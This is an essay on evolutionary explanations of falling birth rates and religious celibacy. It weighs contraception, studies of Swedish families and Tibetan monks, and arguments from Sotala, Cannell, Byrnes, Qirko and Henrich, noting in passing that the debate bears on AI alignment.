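Demographers count births, so contraception avoids the main weakness of most human examples. It is also a favourite case for people who think humans no longer do what evolution built them to do. The argument goes like this:

1. Selection favoured inherited differences that led people to leave more descendants.
2. It did so by building desires for sex, food, status, company and the care of children, among other things. It did not build a desire to spread genes.
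3. In the original environment, people who acted on their desire for sex tended to have children, whether or not they planned to.
4. Contraception lets people satisfy the desire without having the children.
5. People use it, and births have fallen.

On this account, contraception has changed the link between sex and birth but not the drive to have sex. Suppose a couple who have sex regularly conceive in 20% of months without contraception and in 0.5% of months with it (both figures are invented). Their average wait for a pregnancy would rise from five months to 200 months, or nearly 17 years. A jewel beetle that tries to mate with a bottle has responded to the wrong object, but a couple on the pill may have chosen each other very well by the standards of the original environment.

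Humans have not literally escaped natural selection, which continues wherever inherited differences affect how many children people have. Contraception only changes which differences matter. A strong desire for sex was enough when sex led to births anyway, but a desire for children matters more when people can choose. People disagree about whether human desires still serve the result for which selection favoured them. Many of those who argue about this write on AI and hope to learn whether a trained system would keep to its purpose. They often talk past each other because some judge success by how many humans there are, others by what individuals want, and others by where the birth rate is heading.

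### How far births have fallen

The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime if birth rates at each age stayed as they are now. A population replaces itself at a rate slightly above two, because some girls die before they can have children and slightly more boys than girls are born. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990.

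The UN projects a global fertility rate of 2.23 births per woman for 2026. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think this is too high because it does not fully include recent falls in countries such as Egypt and Mexico. They put the rate at 2.19 at most, below the world replacement rate of about 2.20, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They admit that a difference this small could be measurement error.

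National data support their complaint about the projections. Turkey registered 895,374 births in 2025, or 1.42 children per woman, while the UN had projected about 1,046,000 births for 2026 (Sözcü, *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*). In the Philippines, national surveys show that the rate fell from 2.7 in 2017 to 1.7 in 2025, though the UN's estimate is 1.9 (philstar.com, *UN agency*, 2026). Very low rates also occur outside rich countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick give 2025 figures of 0.87 for Thailand, 1.01 for Colombia and 1.35 for Iran.

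In most European countries, fertility fell from more than five children per mother to fewer than three between the later nineteenth century and about 1970, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*. The pill cannot have started this decline, because it did not exist for most of that period.

Contraception also reduces births only when people would rather not have a child. The decline in fertility must therefore depend partly on what else people want, and the usual explanation may be wrong to focus on lust. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists modern contraception's separation of sex from reproduction as one of several evolutionary explanations. Another is that wage-labour markets reward skills, which leads parents to invest heavily in each child's education.

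### Small families in Sweden

Animals with more food usually raise more young, yet the richest human populations in history have the lowest birth rates. Having fewer children may lead to more descendants in later generations. Parents with two children can educate them better and leave each of them more money than parents with four can, and those richer descendants might then have more children of their own. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* notes that many evolutionary demographers have argued for something like this. But the benefit would have to be large, because someone who has two children instead of four ends up with the same number of descendants only if each of the two leaves twice as many as each of the four would have.

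The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed instead that the restraint is a mistake by evolutionary standards. He argued that people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to balance the number of their children against these goals, because wealth and status used to help children survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's prospects. But people's continued striving no longer brings them more descendants, because nearly every child survives anyway and few adults are too poor to reproduce.

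To decide between these accounts, researchers need records of several generations. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, used data on 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, and on all their registered descendants up to the end of 2009. They first compared people who had grown up in families of different sizes. Those from families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to enter university and earned more. A smaller advantage lasted into their grandchildren's generation. The advantage was especially large in families that were already well off.

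Having a small family did not lead to more descendants. Children from large families had higher mortality, but in later generations, descendants of small families were no more likely than those of large families to survive to 16 or to marry by 40, nor did they have more children.

Goodman and colleagues then compared the number of children each member of the Uppsala cohort had with that person's estimated long-term fitness. To estimate fitness, they calculated how many more children each living descendant could expect to have at 2009 birth and death rates, multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild, and so on), and added up the results. Two grandchildren who could each expect 1.8 more children would add 2 × 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.9. The total rose in a straight line with the number of children, without flattening for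 the largest families, so moderate families did not do best in the end. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have left the most descendants.

This is good evidence for a misfire because it compares what people did with an alternative that some of their neighbours took. It is better evidence about Kaplan's proposal than about lust, since the parents of small families did get something that people have long wanted for their children. However, the study did not measure what the parents intended, and people who choose large families may differ from others in ways the records don't show. It covers only one part of one country, which has a generous welfare state. It also counts only a person's own descendants and leaves out help given to relatives, which matters most for people without children, such as celibates. Shorter studies in other rich countries have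 found consistent results over the periods they cover.

### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* objects to the first step of the argument. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets the palest ones reproduce. In Sotala's worked example, each copy of a gene for pale wings leaves 45 copies in the next generation and each copy of the rival gene leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the genes' fitnesses. They measure how strongly the breeder favours pale wings, but the breeder is selecting for paleness, not fitness.

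Sotala thinks the same is true in the wild, where the favoured trait keeps changing. Factory soot made dark wings better camouflage for England's peppered moths, and cleaner air later made pale wings better again. On this view, selection favoured people who wanted sex, children, status and much else, rather than aiming humans at fitness, and people still want those things. Some theorists of biology describe fitness in a similar way. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four major definitions and argues that under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

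A commenter replied that bred moths differ importantly from wild ones because a breeder could choose a colour at random, and that choice would determine the moths' fitnesses. In the wild, dark moths spread because they survived and reproduced better, which was also why a different colour had been favoured before.

The reply seems right. Sotala is also right that fitness was never anyone's aim, but the misfire test doesn't require one.

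Sotala also points out that people limited their families long before the pill, often by killing or neglecting newborns. He cites an anthropological survey in which the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and fieldworkers among the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers want fewer children than farmers do, because foragers must carry small children from camp to camp, while farmers can put children to work. So selection may have given people a way of weighing children against other goods, which leads to small families in some conditions and large ones in others. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that modern life resembles foraging more than farming in this respect. If so, we should expect the same mechanism, working as it always has, to produce small families today.

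This rightly corrects the claim that people once had as many children as they could, but it does not show that the mechanism still serves reproduction. A forager who cannot carry two infants may raise more children to adulthood by keeping only one. In twentieth-century Sweden, nearly every child survived, so people who had fewer children left fewer descendants. Foragers also could not have lived for long at today's lowest fertility rates. At 1.5 children per woman, with replacement at 2.1, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before, and a population of a million would shrink to about 1,200 after twenty generations. If people weigh children against other goods exactly as their ancestors did, and this now leaves them with fewer descendants than an available alternative would, the mechanism has misfired.

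Sotala also cites a 2022 poll in which 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, so 78% had or wanted them. That shows the desire for children is common, but birth rates can still be very low when most people want children. If 78% of women had two children each and the rest had none, the average would be 1.56. To reach 2.1, the mothers would need to have about 2.7 each.

In the discussion that followed his post, Sotala accepted a modest version of the argument, that a desire persists in new conditions even if it no longer has its old effect. He rejected the stronger claim that modern behaviour has nothing to do with what selection favoured. The evidence supports him on both points. People who have two children and pay for their education are behaving in a way their ancestors would recognise, but they are leaving fewer descendants than they could.

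### Ten thousand times as many humans

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures a species' success roughly by how many copies of its genes exist. On that measure, he puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. He argues that many individuals will fail to reproduce, but that this doesn't matter at the level of the species. If intelligence generally led animals to stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs that had died out, but we have found none.

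His critics answer that selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals in the same population, whether or not they make the species more numerous. Suppose that carriers of some gene always have 5% more children than non-carriers, but that everyone has fewer children as the gene spreads, so the average falls from 2.4 at the start to 1.8 once everybody carries it. The gene will still spread to everybody, and the population will then shrink. Cannell replied that groups burdened with such genes die out and others replace them. That can happen, but competition within a population usually works faster, and biologists mostly use it to explain adaptations.

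Cannell also replied more simply that humans have not failed by any reasonable measure, so the exact choice of measure doesn't matter. This is true of the past. But as countries grew richer, deaths fell before births did, so the human population became so large in large part because more children survived. Its size is much weaker evidence that people who can easily avoid having children will have enough of them.

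Population size also responds slowly to a change in births. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, counts 121 countries and territories at or below replacement fertility, home to more than 70% of the world's people. It expects 58 of them to have larger populations in 2050 than now because so many of their people are young, according to Baq.kz's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?*. A species could therefore look very successful by Cannell's measure for decades after its members had stopped replacing themselves.

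The absence of ruins is also weak evidence. As Cannell acknowledges, nobody would be here to discuss the matter if our own ancestors had died out this way. Humans have had contraceptives and birth registers for only a very short time.

### Why so few men donate sperm

A comment on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* argues that if people really wanted to spread their genes, some of them would live very differently, and it uses sperm donation as an example. A man who travels to meet would-be mothers, or donates through clinics, can father dozens or even hundreds of children at little expense, while most men have one or two. By the commenter's reckoning, nearly all men are passing up a gain in reproduction of more than 10,000%. The strongest selection ever found in human evolution, for the ability to digest milk in adulthood, involved an advantage of about 5%. A man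 who cared only about spreading his genes would live on a few dollars a day, spend the rest of his money paying women to bear his children, and urge his brothers to do the same.

The figure is too high for men in general. Demand for donated sperm is limited, so if every man volunteered, each would father very few children this way. Many countries also limit how many families one donor may help. But a single man could still father many children by donating, and hardly any try. The argument therefore succeeds against the view that people pursue reproduction in any form. Tooby, Cosmides and Symons never held that view, and theirs predicts that few men would try to donate, because no ancestor could have gained from a taste for donating sperm.

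The number of sperm donors does not explain why births have fallen. More donors would change which men become fathers, but about as many babies would be born as before unless more women wanted to have them.

The post that drew this comment also has a point, because lust alone cannot explain why people go through pregnancy and years of childcare when they could avoid both, or why some undergo difficult fertility treatment, which involves no sex. People do want children, but they want children to raise, and donating sperm does not give the donor a child to raise.

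The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, separates the question of whether people still pursue the particular goals that used to lead to reproduction from the question of whether achieving those goals still leads to it. Dynomight scored modern people out of ten on seven such goals, giving 10 for the pursuit of status, 9 for self-protection and 7 for parenting, with an average of 8.2 across all seven. The scores are made up, but few people would put them near zero. On this view, the goals have survived quite well, and the problem is mainly that achieving them no longer leads to as many descendants as possible. Dynomight also gives the opposing case, that births are falling because people care too little about parenting. The Swedish study suggests a combination of the two, in which parents may have fewer children because they care a great deal about them.

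### Sexual desire and pornography

In *Human sexuality as an interesting case study of alignment*, Beren Millidge says he thinks selection succeeded remarkably well in making people want sex. The desire appears around puberty, after a decade or more of learning that genes could not control in detail. People usually want sex before they have had any, and they often still want it after a bad first experience. Pornography differs greatly from anything in the environment humans evolved in, yet Millidge finds that it has had relatively little apparent effect on sexual behaviour.

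That last claim is an impression, and he gives no figures for it. Dynomight, also without figures, has the opposite impression, that technology has provided substitutes and somewhat reduced people's interest in finding partners. Most people plainly don't prefer pornography to a partner, so it doesn't work on them as solar panels work on mayflies, though it could have a smaller effect. To show that pornography causes a misfire, researchers would have to find that people have fewer children because of it.

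Millidge accepts that the link between sex and children has largely broken, so his argument is about the drive rather than its result. One commenter objected that sexual desire, however robust, is still only a proxy for fitness. Both are right, because a desire can survive an enormous change in conditions even if its old consequences don't, and contraception could hardly have spread so widely if people had lost interest in sex.

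Another commenter noted that sex also bonds couples. If that bond helped ancestors raise children together, then sex with contraception may still do part of what selection favoured it for. A couple who use contraception to space out their births, and stay together to raise the children, may leave no fewer descendants as a result. So a single act of protected sex is not a misfire in itself, and the test has to count the descendants people leave over a lifetime.

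### Could selection reverse the decline?

Cannell expects selection to correct any serious shortfall in births, because genes that make people want children will spread if too many other people have none. A commenter on his post added that groups with high fertility, such as the Amish, will make up a growing share of the population. The reasoning is sound, but its importance depends on how quickly these changes happen.

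Breeders estimate how much selection will change a trait in one generation by multiplying how far the parents of the next generation differ from the average by the share of that difference that their offspring inherit. For family size, the parents' average counts each person once per child, so someone with four children counts four times and childless people do not count. The parents' average therefore exceeds the population's by the variance divided by the mean. If people have 1.5 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2, the parents' average is higher by 1.44 / 1.5 = 0.96. If they pass on a tenth of any difference, the next generation has about 0.1 more children each. At that pace, the average would take seven generations, or about 210 years, to rise above 2.1.

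These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that nothing else changes, when in reality much else does. According to Qazinform, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that births per woman in the average country fell by about 0.062 a year between 1950 and 2023. A decline that fast would cancel the effect of a generation of selection in less than two years.

A tenth may be too high for some populations. In Uppsala, people who grew up in families of seven or more had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families of one or two, a difference that could be due to chance. Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data, so they could not separate inheritance from upbringing.

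Studies of both traditional and modern populations have also consistently found that selection favours having a first child earlier. But Goodman and colleagues point out that an early start does not help a lineage if fertility is below replacement and the early starters have no more children in total. Shorter generations may then just make the lineage die out sooner.

*Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* reports that the men who scored lowest on military tests had 0.58 fewer children than their brothers with average scores, and the highest scorers had 0.14 more. The commenter who mentioned the Amish had supposed the opposite, that less intelligent people have more children. The study does not cover women, for whom the pattern may be different.

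*Current global status of male reproductive health* suggests that weaker selection for high fertility, together with assisted conception, may keep genes for poor fertility in the population. Those genes affect the ability to conceive, whereas Cannell was thinking of the wish for children. People could come to want more children and also need more medical help to have them.

Groups that value large families may grow much faster than genes for wanting children can spread. But these groups pass on their way of life largely through upbringing, so their share of future populations will depend on how many of their children stay and raise large families themselves.

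## How can a brain shaped by reproduction choose celibacy?

A couple who use contraception satisfy their sexual desire without the pregnancies it once led to, while a celibate monk leaves the desire unsatisfied. If his celibacy is a misfire, the mechanism misfiring cannot be his sex drive, which still motivates him to seek sex as it did his ancestors. Some other motive must be stronger, and must stay stronger for decades.

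Scott Alexander's *Willpower, Human and Machine* sketches how one part of a mind might overrule another. In this account, a person's sense of self belongs to a part that makes long-term plans and competes with older instincts. Which wins depends partly on fixed rules and partly on which has brought more reward in the past. Alexander admits that he doesn't know how true this story is. It is also incomplete, because a plan alone doesn't motivate anyone. Someone who plans to stay celibate must want something he expects the plan to bring, such as salvation, respect or a secure home. Most explanations of religious celibacy propose what that something is, or how other people make it attractive.

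### Does the desire go away?

The precautions that religious communities take against sex suggest that monks and nuns still feel sexual desire, which makes their celibacy much harder to explain. The anthropologist Hector Qirko (2004) surveyed monastic life in several religions in *Altruistic Celibacy, Kin-Cue Manipulation, and the Development of Religious Institutions*. The ban on sex is one of the most important provisions in the written code for Buddhist monks and nuns. Hindus who meant to stay celibate for life were supposed to begin before they had any experience of sex. Young female ascetics in the Indian city of Varanasi went out only in chaperoned groups.

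It is harder to say how often celibates break their vows. Qirko cites fieldwork in Burma in the 1960s, where monks reportedly kept their vows strictly, and histories of the Shakers, an American Protestant sect, which mention few known infractions. The true number could be higher, because anyone who breaks a vow has reason to hide it, and so does an order that depends on public donations. These reports are good evidence that many people can keep the vow, but they don't reliably show how many fail.

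Frequent breaches would show that the drive is still active, but rare breaches wouldn't prove that it has gone, because people who struggle most with a vow can leave. If 40 of 100 novices eventually left to marry and the other 60 kept their vows until they died, a survey inside the monastery would find perfect obedience and miss the 40 whose wish for sex or a family outweighed the vow. Researchers would have to follow everyone who entered, including those who left, to measure how well the vow holds.

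### The approval of people one admires

*Social drives 2* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) proposes a motive that could be strong enough to make someone choose celibacy. Byrnes studies human social drives in the hope of designing safer AI. He thinks the human brain has an inborn reward, which he calls Approval Reward, that makes it pleasant when friends or people we admire feel good about us and unpleasant when they feel bad about us. It makes people seek credit, avoid blame, and follow the norms of those they look up to. The opinions of people who seem unimportant matter much less, which is why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

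Imagining that an admired friend is watching also triggers the reward, giving a faint version of the pleasure of real praise. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day without noticing, and that over time it changes which desires they regard as their own. In his example, a person likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If his friends admire walkers and look down on readers, he will think of walking as what he really wants and of reading as a bad habit that gets in the way. He will then use willpower to walk instead of read, whereas among bookish friends he would do the reverse.

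A vow of celibacy could work the same way, though it demands a much greater sacrifice than Byrnes's everyday examples. A novice looks up to older monks, who admire chastity. When he imagines how they would see him, keeping the vow feels good and breaking it feels shameful. He comes to see the vow as his own wish and lust as an intrusion. The imagined approval is weaker than lust at its strongest, but he can call it to mind at any time. He may also believe that a god or a dead teacher is watching when no monk is.

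On this account, monks should mostly keep the vow even when they are sure nobody will find out. Byrnes compares the feeling to the anxiety of someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, who knows it can't get out. But he allows that the effect may be small, and that people also have reasons to break norms once they are confident of getting away with it. Breaches should therefore be more common in private. They should also be more common when a monk stops admiring the people around him. And since people who meet disapproval often look for new friends, a monk who keeps failing may leave the order instead of reforming.

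Research on pride gives the idea some support. In Estrada's report for the University of California, Santa Barbara, the psychologist Daniel Sznycer describes pride as an internal reward that draws people towards acts for which others will value them. He argues that our ancestors needed this reward because they had no hospitals, police or insurance and depended on other people's goodwill. But this evidence concerns pride in general rather than vows. Byrnes's more detailed account depends on there being particular groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and he says that nobody has identified them.

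If a monk stays celibate because he wants approval, his case resembles contraception, which also lets people satisfy an evolved drive without having children. Approval used to bring help, allies and probably mates, so people who wanted it tended to leave more descendants. In the monastery, he gets approval on the condition that he has no children.

### Strangers who live as brothers

*Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2022) attributes a broader version of this idea to Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works* (1997). On that view, celibacy results from a mismatch between life in large, recent societies and minds adapted to the Pleistocene, the long period before farming. It predicts that organised celibacy should be rare or absent where people live in small bands. But it doesn't explain which part of the mind goes wrong, or why the result is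 celibacy and not some other behaviour that lowers reproductive success.

Qirko does name a part. Building on work by Gary Johnson about soldiers, he argues that monasteries make use of the responses that people evolved for helping relatives. Besides a shared childhood, he counts resemblance and words like "brother" among the cues to kinship. An institution that reproduces these cues among strangers may lead them to make sacrifices for each other that they would normally make only for family. Qirko therefore expected institutions that demand celibacy to do five things:

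- keep members in close company, as families do
- make members look and behave alike
- use the language of kinship
- recruit the young
- keep members away from their real relatives

In work published in 2001 and 2002, he looked for these practices in a standard sample of 186 societies. He found institutions of celibacy in 32 of them, in 41 separate settings. In 26 of those settings, people practised celibacy outside any family. Most of the 26 fitted the pattern, though the descriptions were often sketchy.

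The robes of Buddhist monks were so alike that each monk had to mark his own with a small dark dot. In the Dasanami, a Hindu order more than a thousand years old, pupils of the same teacher are "guru brothers", and a senior monk who studied alongside one's teacher is an "uncle guru". The Shakers called each other brother and sister and lived in houses they called families. Children who joined with their parents lived apart from them, and in one Shaker song the singer calls their own relatives ugly and hateful.

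These practices are real and widespread, but it is less certain that they work by imitating kinship, because most of them would also strengthen the wish for approval. A boy who leaves home young and lives only with monks soon has nobody else to admire, and he can tell from their identical robes whose opinion counts. Only the language of kinship clearly favours Qirko's explanation, but people also call leaders "father" in many settings where nobody gives up sex. To test the idea, we would also need to know whether comparable institutions that ask less of their members, such as ordinary boarding schools, use fewer of these cues.

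Celibacy is hard to explain as a sacrifice for fellow monks whom the brain mistakes for brothers, because people don't usually give up having children even for real brothers. A nephew is only half as closely related to a man as his own child is, so a man who gave up two children to help a full brother would break even only if the brother had four more as a result. A monk's fellow monks will have no children, so even if they were his brothers, no nephews would make up for the children he gave up. Feelings of kinship don't depend on this calculation, though, and could still make a monk willing to work hard, share his goods and stay in the monastery.

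Qirko's claim is close to this. He thinks individuals may take up celibacy for various personal or cultural reasons, and that the imitation of kinship appears later, when a leader has attracted many unrelated followers and must hold them together. In India, organised groups of ascetics developed after cities had grown and travel had become safer, and Christian monasteries spread under similar conditions in the Roman Empire. This fits a mismatch explanation, because the recruits were now strangers. But the same changes also produced enough surplus food and wealth to support people who begged or prayed for a living, and monasteries would have needed that surplus whatever the explanation for celibacy.

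There is better evidence for why an institution would want celibate members. Members without spouses or children have fewer reasons to keep anything back from the group. The Amana Society, a religious community that moved from Germany to the United States in 1843, valued celibacy but did not require it. Family ties gradually grew stronger again, and in 1932 the members voted to turn their commune into a joint-stock corporation. The Children of God, a sect founded in California, began with young recruits who lived communally, but they gave more of their time to their families as they married and had children.

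MacIntyre (2004), in *Was Religion a Kinship Surrogate?*, suggests that "pseudokinship", treating people who look or believe alike as relatives, is much older than monasteries. Among ancestral primates, he argues, any behaviour that made an individual's family seem larger would have spread. If he is right, pseudokinship was useful in itself, not just an error that institutions exploited, and lifelong celibacy would be an extreme outcome of a normally beneficial tendency.

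### An idea that spreads by teaching

Richard Dawkins offered a different kind of explanation in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he coined the word "meme" for an idea or habit that people copy from each other. A gene for celibacy would normally die out, but an idea in favour of celibacy can survive because it passes from teacher to pupil rather than from parent to child. Dawkins imagined priests recommending celibacy to boys who had not yet decided what to do with their lives. If marriage took time and attention that a priest could otherwise spend influencing people, the idea of a celibate priesthood might spread better than the idea of a married one.

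An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that each celibate priest persuades an average of 1.2 boys to become celibate priests. Each married priest has less time to teach and is followed by an average of 0.9 married priests, including any sons who take up his work. Starting with 100 of each, there would be about 249 celibate priests and 59 married ones after five generations. The celibate priests would have grown in number without having children, because they recruited other people's sons.

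A group whose members are all celibate depends completely on recruits. The Shakers had nineteen communities by 1826, but they had no children to replace members who died, and the sect dwindled almost to nothing when converts became scarce. The claim that celibate clergy spread a religion better than married clergy do has weaker support. Micheletti and colleagues point out that Protestant churches and Japanese Zen Buddhism both stopped requiring celibacy. Protestantism has spread well without it. Celibacy may help a religion spread only in some conditions, or it may survive because it belongs to a larger set of beliefs that people adopt together.

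Dawkins's argument is about why the idea persists in a population, not why a particular boy finds it persuasive. To explain that, we still need something like the wish for approval, or a reason to think that the priest means what he says.

### Costly proof of belief

Humans learn a great deal from what others tell them, so they can be misled by people who profit from spreading beliefs they don't hold themselves. In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that selection therefore favoured learners who check whether people's actions match their words. These learners give more weight to a belief when the speaker does something that would be foolish if he did not hold it. Henrich called such actions credibility-enhancing displays.

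A celibate priest, for example, says that the rewards of the next life outweigh the pleasures of this one, and gives up sex and marriage. Those who watch him become more likely to believe, and some make sacrifices of their own, which persuade others in turn. If the religion also teaches people to cooperate, groups that hold it may do better than their rivals and spread it further. A ScienceAlert article on the monk study describes a more general form of this view, in which people conform blindly to a norm that puts them at a considerable disadvantage as individuals but benefits the group.

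If Henrich is right, celibacy should matter most where others can see it, since a man who abstained secretly would persuade nobody. Learning that a priest had broken his vow should weaken belief more than learning that he had broken a rule that was easy to keep. Laypeople should also trust and support clergy more when their vows are harder to keep. Buddhist laypeople's support for monks fits this, since they pay for monasteries and the monks' daily food. But they also expect religious merit in return, so their gifts don't show that celibacy persuades them.

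Qirko reports that Christian orders kept their uniform clothing and hairstyles even where members had no contact with outsiders. This fits Henrich's account less well, because it looks more like a way of binding members together than a display to the public. But monks may also need to convince each other.

Henrich's account explains why a vow of celibacy persuades observers better than it explains why a priest takes one. A priest who already believes doesn't need to prove it to himself, and one who doesn't believe would be giving up an enormous amount for influence. The vow makes most sense for someone who sincerely thinks it worthwhile, perhaps because he once watched an admired teacher keep it.

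### Boys who were sent and adults who chose

Many celibates did not choose the vow. In Burma, boys could become novices at eight, sometimes younger. Recruits to Christian orders were typically fourteen or fifteen, though many were younger. Micheletti and colleagues list the reasons Tibetan families have given for making a son a monk. A lama might have told the parents of a sick boy to send him to the monastery if he recovered. Other families wanted religious merit, could not afford to feed another child, or wanted to keep their land and herds undivided. Only one listed reason, that the boy had shown an interest in monks, has much to do with his own wishes.

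A boy who enters a monastery at eight gives up sex before he has felt any desire for it. When he does feel desire, he must decide whether to leave, and leaving may be difficult. St Benedict's sixth-century rule required parents who gave a child to a monastery to agree to withhold resources from him. A Burmese monk gave up his possessions and his right to inherit when he was ordained. Micheletti and colleagues also mention an argument that orders keep their members partly because those who leave face ostracism. A young man with no land, no trade and an angry family may stay celibate because his chances of marrying are poor anyway. In that case his celibacy may not be a misfire, because he has no better alternative.

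Adults who choose celibacy are harder to explain. Under the traditional Buddhist code, nobody could be fully ordained before twenty, and a Burmese candidate had to attest that he was free, solvent and of sound mind. Such a man knows roughly what he is giving up and could do something else. His beliefs and the people he admires are more likely to motivate him than childhood companionship or his parents' plans.

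The effect of a vow of celibacy on reproduction also depends on when a person takes it. In the Hindu ideal of four stages of life, a man studies as a celibate youth, then marries and raises children, and may later withdraw with his wife to live as celibate hermits. By then they have had their children, so the vow barely changes how many descendants they leave.

Comparing people who entered monasteries at different ages could help distinguish between the explanations, as age of adoption did in Arthur Wolf's research on Taiwanese marriages. Qirko's account predicts that people who entered as children should be more attached to the monastery, because cues of kinship work best early in life. If informed choice matters more, people who entered as adults should be more likely to stay. Researchers would need to compare people with similar prospects outside the monastery, since those who entered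 as boys may stay only because they have nowhere else to go.

Parish priests can also be compared with monks of the same church. Many priests train together but then live alone, while monks continue to live with their "brothers". If daily cues of kinship sustain the vow of celibacy, priests should break it more often than monks do. If approval sustains it, the difference should shrink when a priest works among parishioners who admire him for his celibacy. This would be hard to test well because monks also have fewer opportunities to break the vow.

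### Misfire or by-product?

If Qirko is right, celibacy is partly a misfire. The responses that support it evolved for living among relatives, but strangers who supply the same cues now trigger them. Pinker's explanation makes celibacy a misfire by definition. In Dawkins's and Henrich's accounts, it looks more like a by-product of the ability to learn from other people. Selection favoured that ability because it was useful, and a few people who have it learn to be celibate. Like a reed warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg, a monk may be following a rule that works well on average. His rule is for deciding whom to believe.

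The wish for approval may still increase reproduction, with celibacy as a by-product, or it may have begun to misfire. To find out, researchers would have to count the descendants of everyone with a strong wish for approval, not only those who become monks. In an invented example, people with a strong wish for approval average 2.1 children if they stay outside the monastery, while everyone else averages 2.0. If 1% of the approval-seekers become celibate, their overall average is 0.99 × 2.1, or about 2.08, so the trait still increases reproduction and celibacy is a by-product of it. If 10% become celibate, the average falls to 1.89, below everyone else's. The two averages are equal when just under 5% become celibate. If monasteries raised the share above that level, the wish for approval has begun to misfire.

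In real populations, the share of people who are celibate can be much higher than 5%. Micheletti and colleagues surveyed 21 villages of Amdo Tibetans in western China, where households reported 3,591 living people, including 268 monks. If about half of those people were male, roughly one male in seven was a monk. But parents there usually made the decision, so their motives need testing as well as the monk's. The calculation also leaves out relatives, and in these villages men with a monk brother had more children than men whose brothers were all laymen.

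## Does a monk's celibacy help his family to reproduce?

A man with no children can still spread his genes if his celibacy lets his relatives have more children. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that parents might gain in this way when one of their offspring became celibate. A family has only so much land and livestock, and a son who never marries leaves more for his brothers. If his brothers then have enough extra children to make up for those he would have had, sending him to a monastery is not a misfire in terms of his parents' reproduction, though he might have passed on more of his own genes by having children himself.

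### Brothers, sisters and fathers in Gansu

Micheletti and colleagues tested the idea in the Amdo Tibetan villages of Gansu province, where people herd yaks and sheep and farm small plots. Wealth passes down the male line, and a bride usually goes to live with her husband's family. The eldest son generally inherits the household, so monks are mostly second or later sons. The government closed the monasteries in 1958, and they reopened around 1980. Since the late 1980s, the government has limited families to three children.

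In 2017 the researchers interviewed the heads of 530 households and used the answers to build family trees. They compared living men born between 1961 and 2000, allowing for decade of birth, household wealth and several other differences. Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were all laymen, and about as many as men with no brothers.

Micheletti and colleagues think that a monk helps his family mainly by not competing for its property, because men with a monk brother do about as well as only sons. Monks also command respect and receive gifts, but if these helped their brothers much, men with a monk brother should do better than only sons.

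If so, a monk's sisters should gain little, since they were not competing with him for the inheritance. The researchers found no clear evidence that women with a monk brother had more children than women whose brothers were all laymen. But they could compare only 174 women, and the result is compatible with anything from about a third fewer children to 80% more, so it doesn't show that sisters gain less than brothers do.

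The explanation by property also has a gap. Zhou, Ge and colleagues studied the same population in *Monks relax sibling competition over parental resources in Tibetan populations* (2022), and reported in an article for The Conversation that men with a monk brother owned more yaks. But the number of yaks a household owned did not predict how many children its men had. Perhaps land matters more, or a man's wealth when he is looking for a wife. The survey recorded only household wealth in 2017.

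None of these comparisons includes the children the monk himself might have had, so the researchers also compared the number of grandchildren of men with and without a monk son. Among 2,269 men with at least one child, those with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as those without. Other things being equal, they should have had fewer, because they had one fewer son to give them grandchildren.

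### How much must the brothers gain?

Micheletti and colleagues also built a mathematical model to find out when selection would favour celibacy. In the model, they assume that people inherit the tendency to become a monk genetically. They think people actually pass it on through culture, and they assume genetic inheritance only to work out whose reproduction the practice serves.

In the model, the men of each village compete for a limited number of chances to father children. Suppose that a monk does nothing for his family except drop out of this competition. Another man takes his place and may be a relative. Selection would favour the boy's celibacy only if

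−c + c(1 − d)²r > 0

Here c is the reproduction the monk gives up by being celibate, d is the chance that a young man moves away before marrying, and r is the average relatedness between boys born in the same village. The factor 1 − d appears twice because the monk frees a place at home only if he would have stayed, and the man who takes it is a relative only if he stayed too. If d is 0.2 and r is 0.25, the monk recovers 0.8² × 0.25, or 16%, of what he gives up. Since neither (1 − d)² nor r can be greater than 1, he can never recover more than he gives up, and the condition is never met. Parents can't gain either, because too much of the benefit goes to other people's sons. Celibacy would therefore not evolve merely because it left more wives for the rest of the village.

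The result changes if a monk also gives his brothers a competitive benefit, b, for example by leaving them his share of the land. A full brother shares half of a monk's genes by descent, so the monk gains only if b is more than twice c. The threshold is actually slightly higher, about 2.5 times c with the figures above, because his brothers' extra children partly replace children that other relatives in the village would have had.

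His parents gain whenever b is greater than c, a much lower threshold than the monk's, because they are equally related to all their sons and a grandchild from one is worth as much to them as a grandchild from another. When b is large enough for the parents to gain but too small for the monk to, selection favours one choice by the parents and a different one by their child. Biologists call this parent–offspring conflict.

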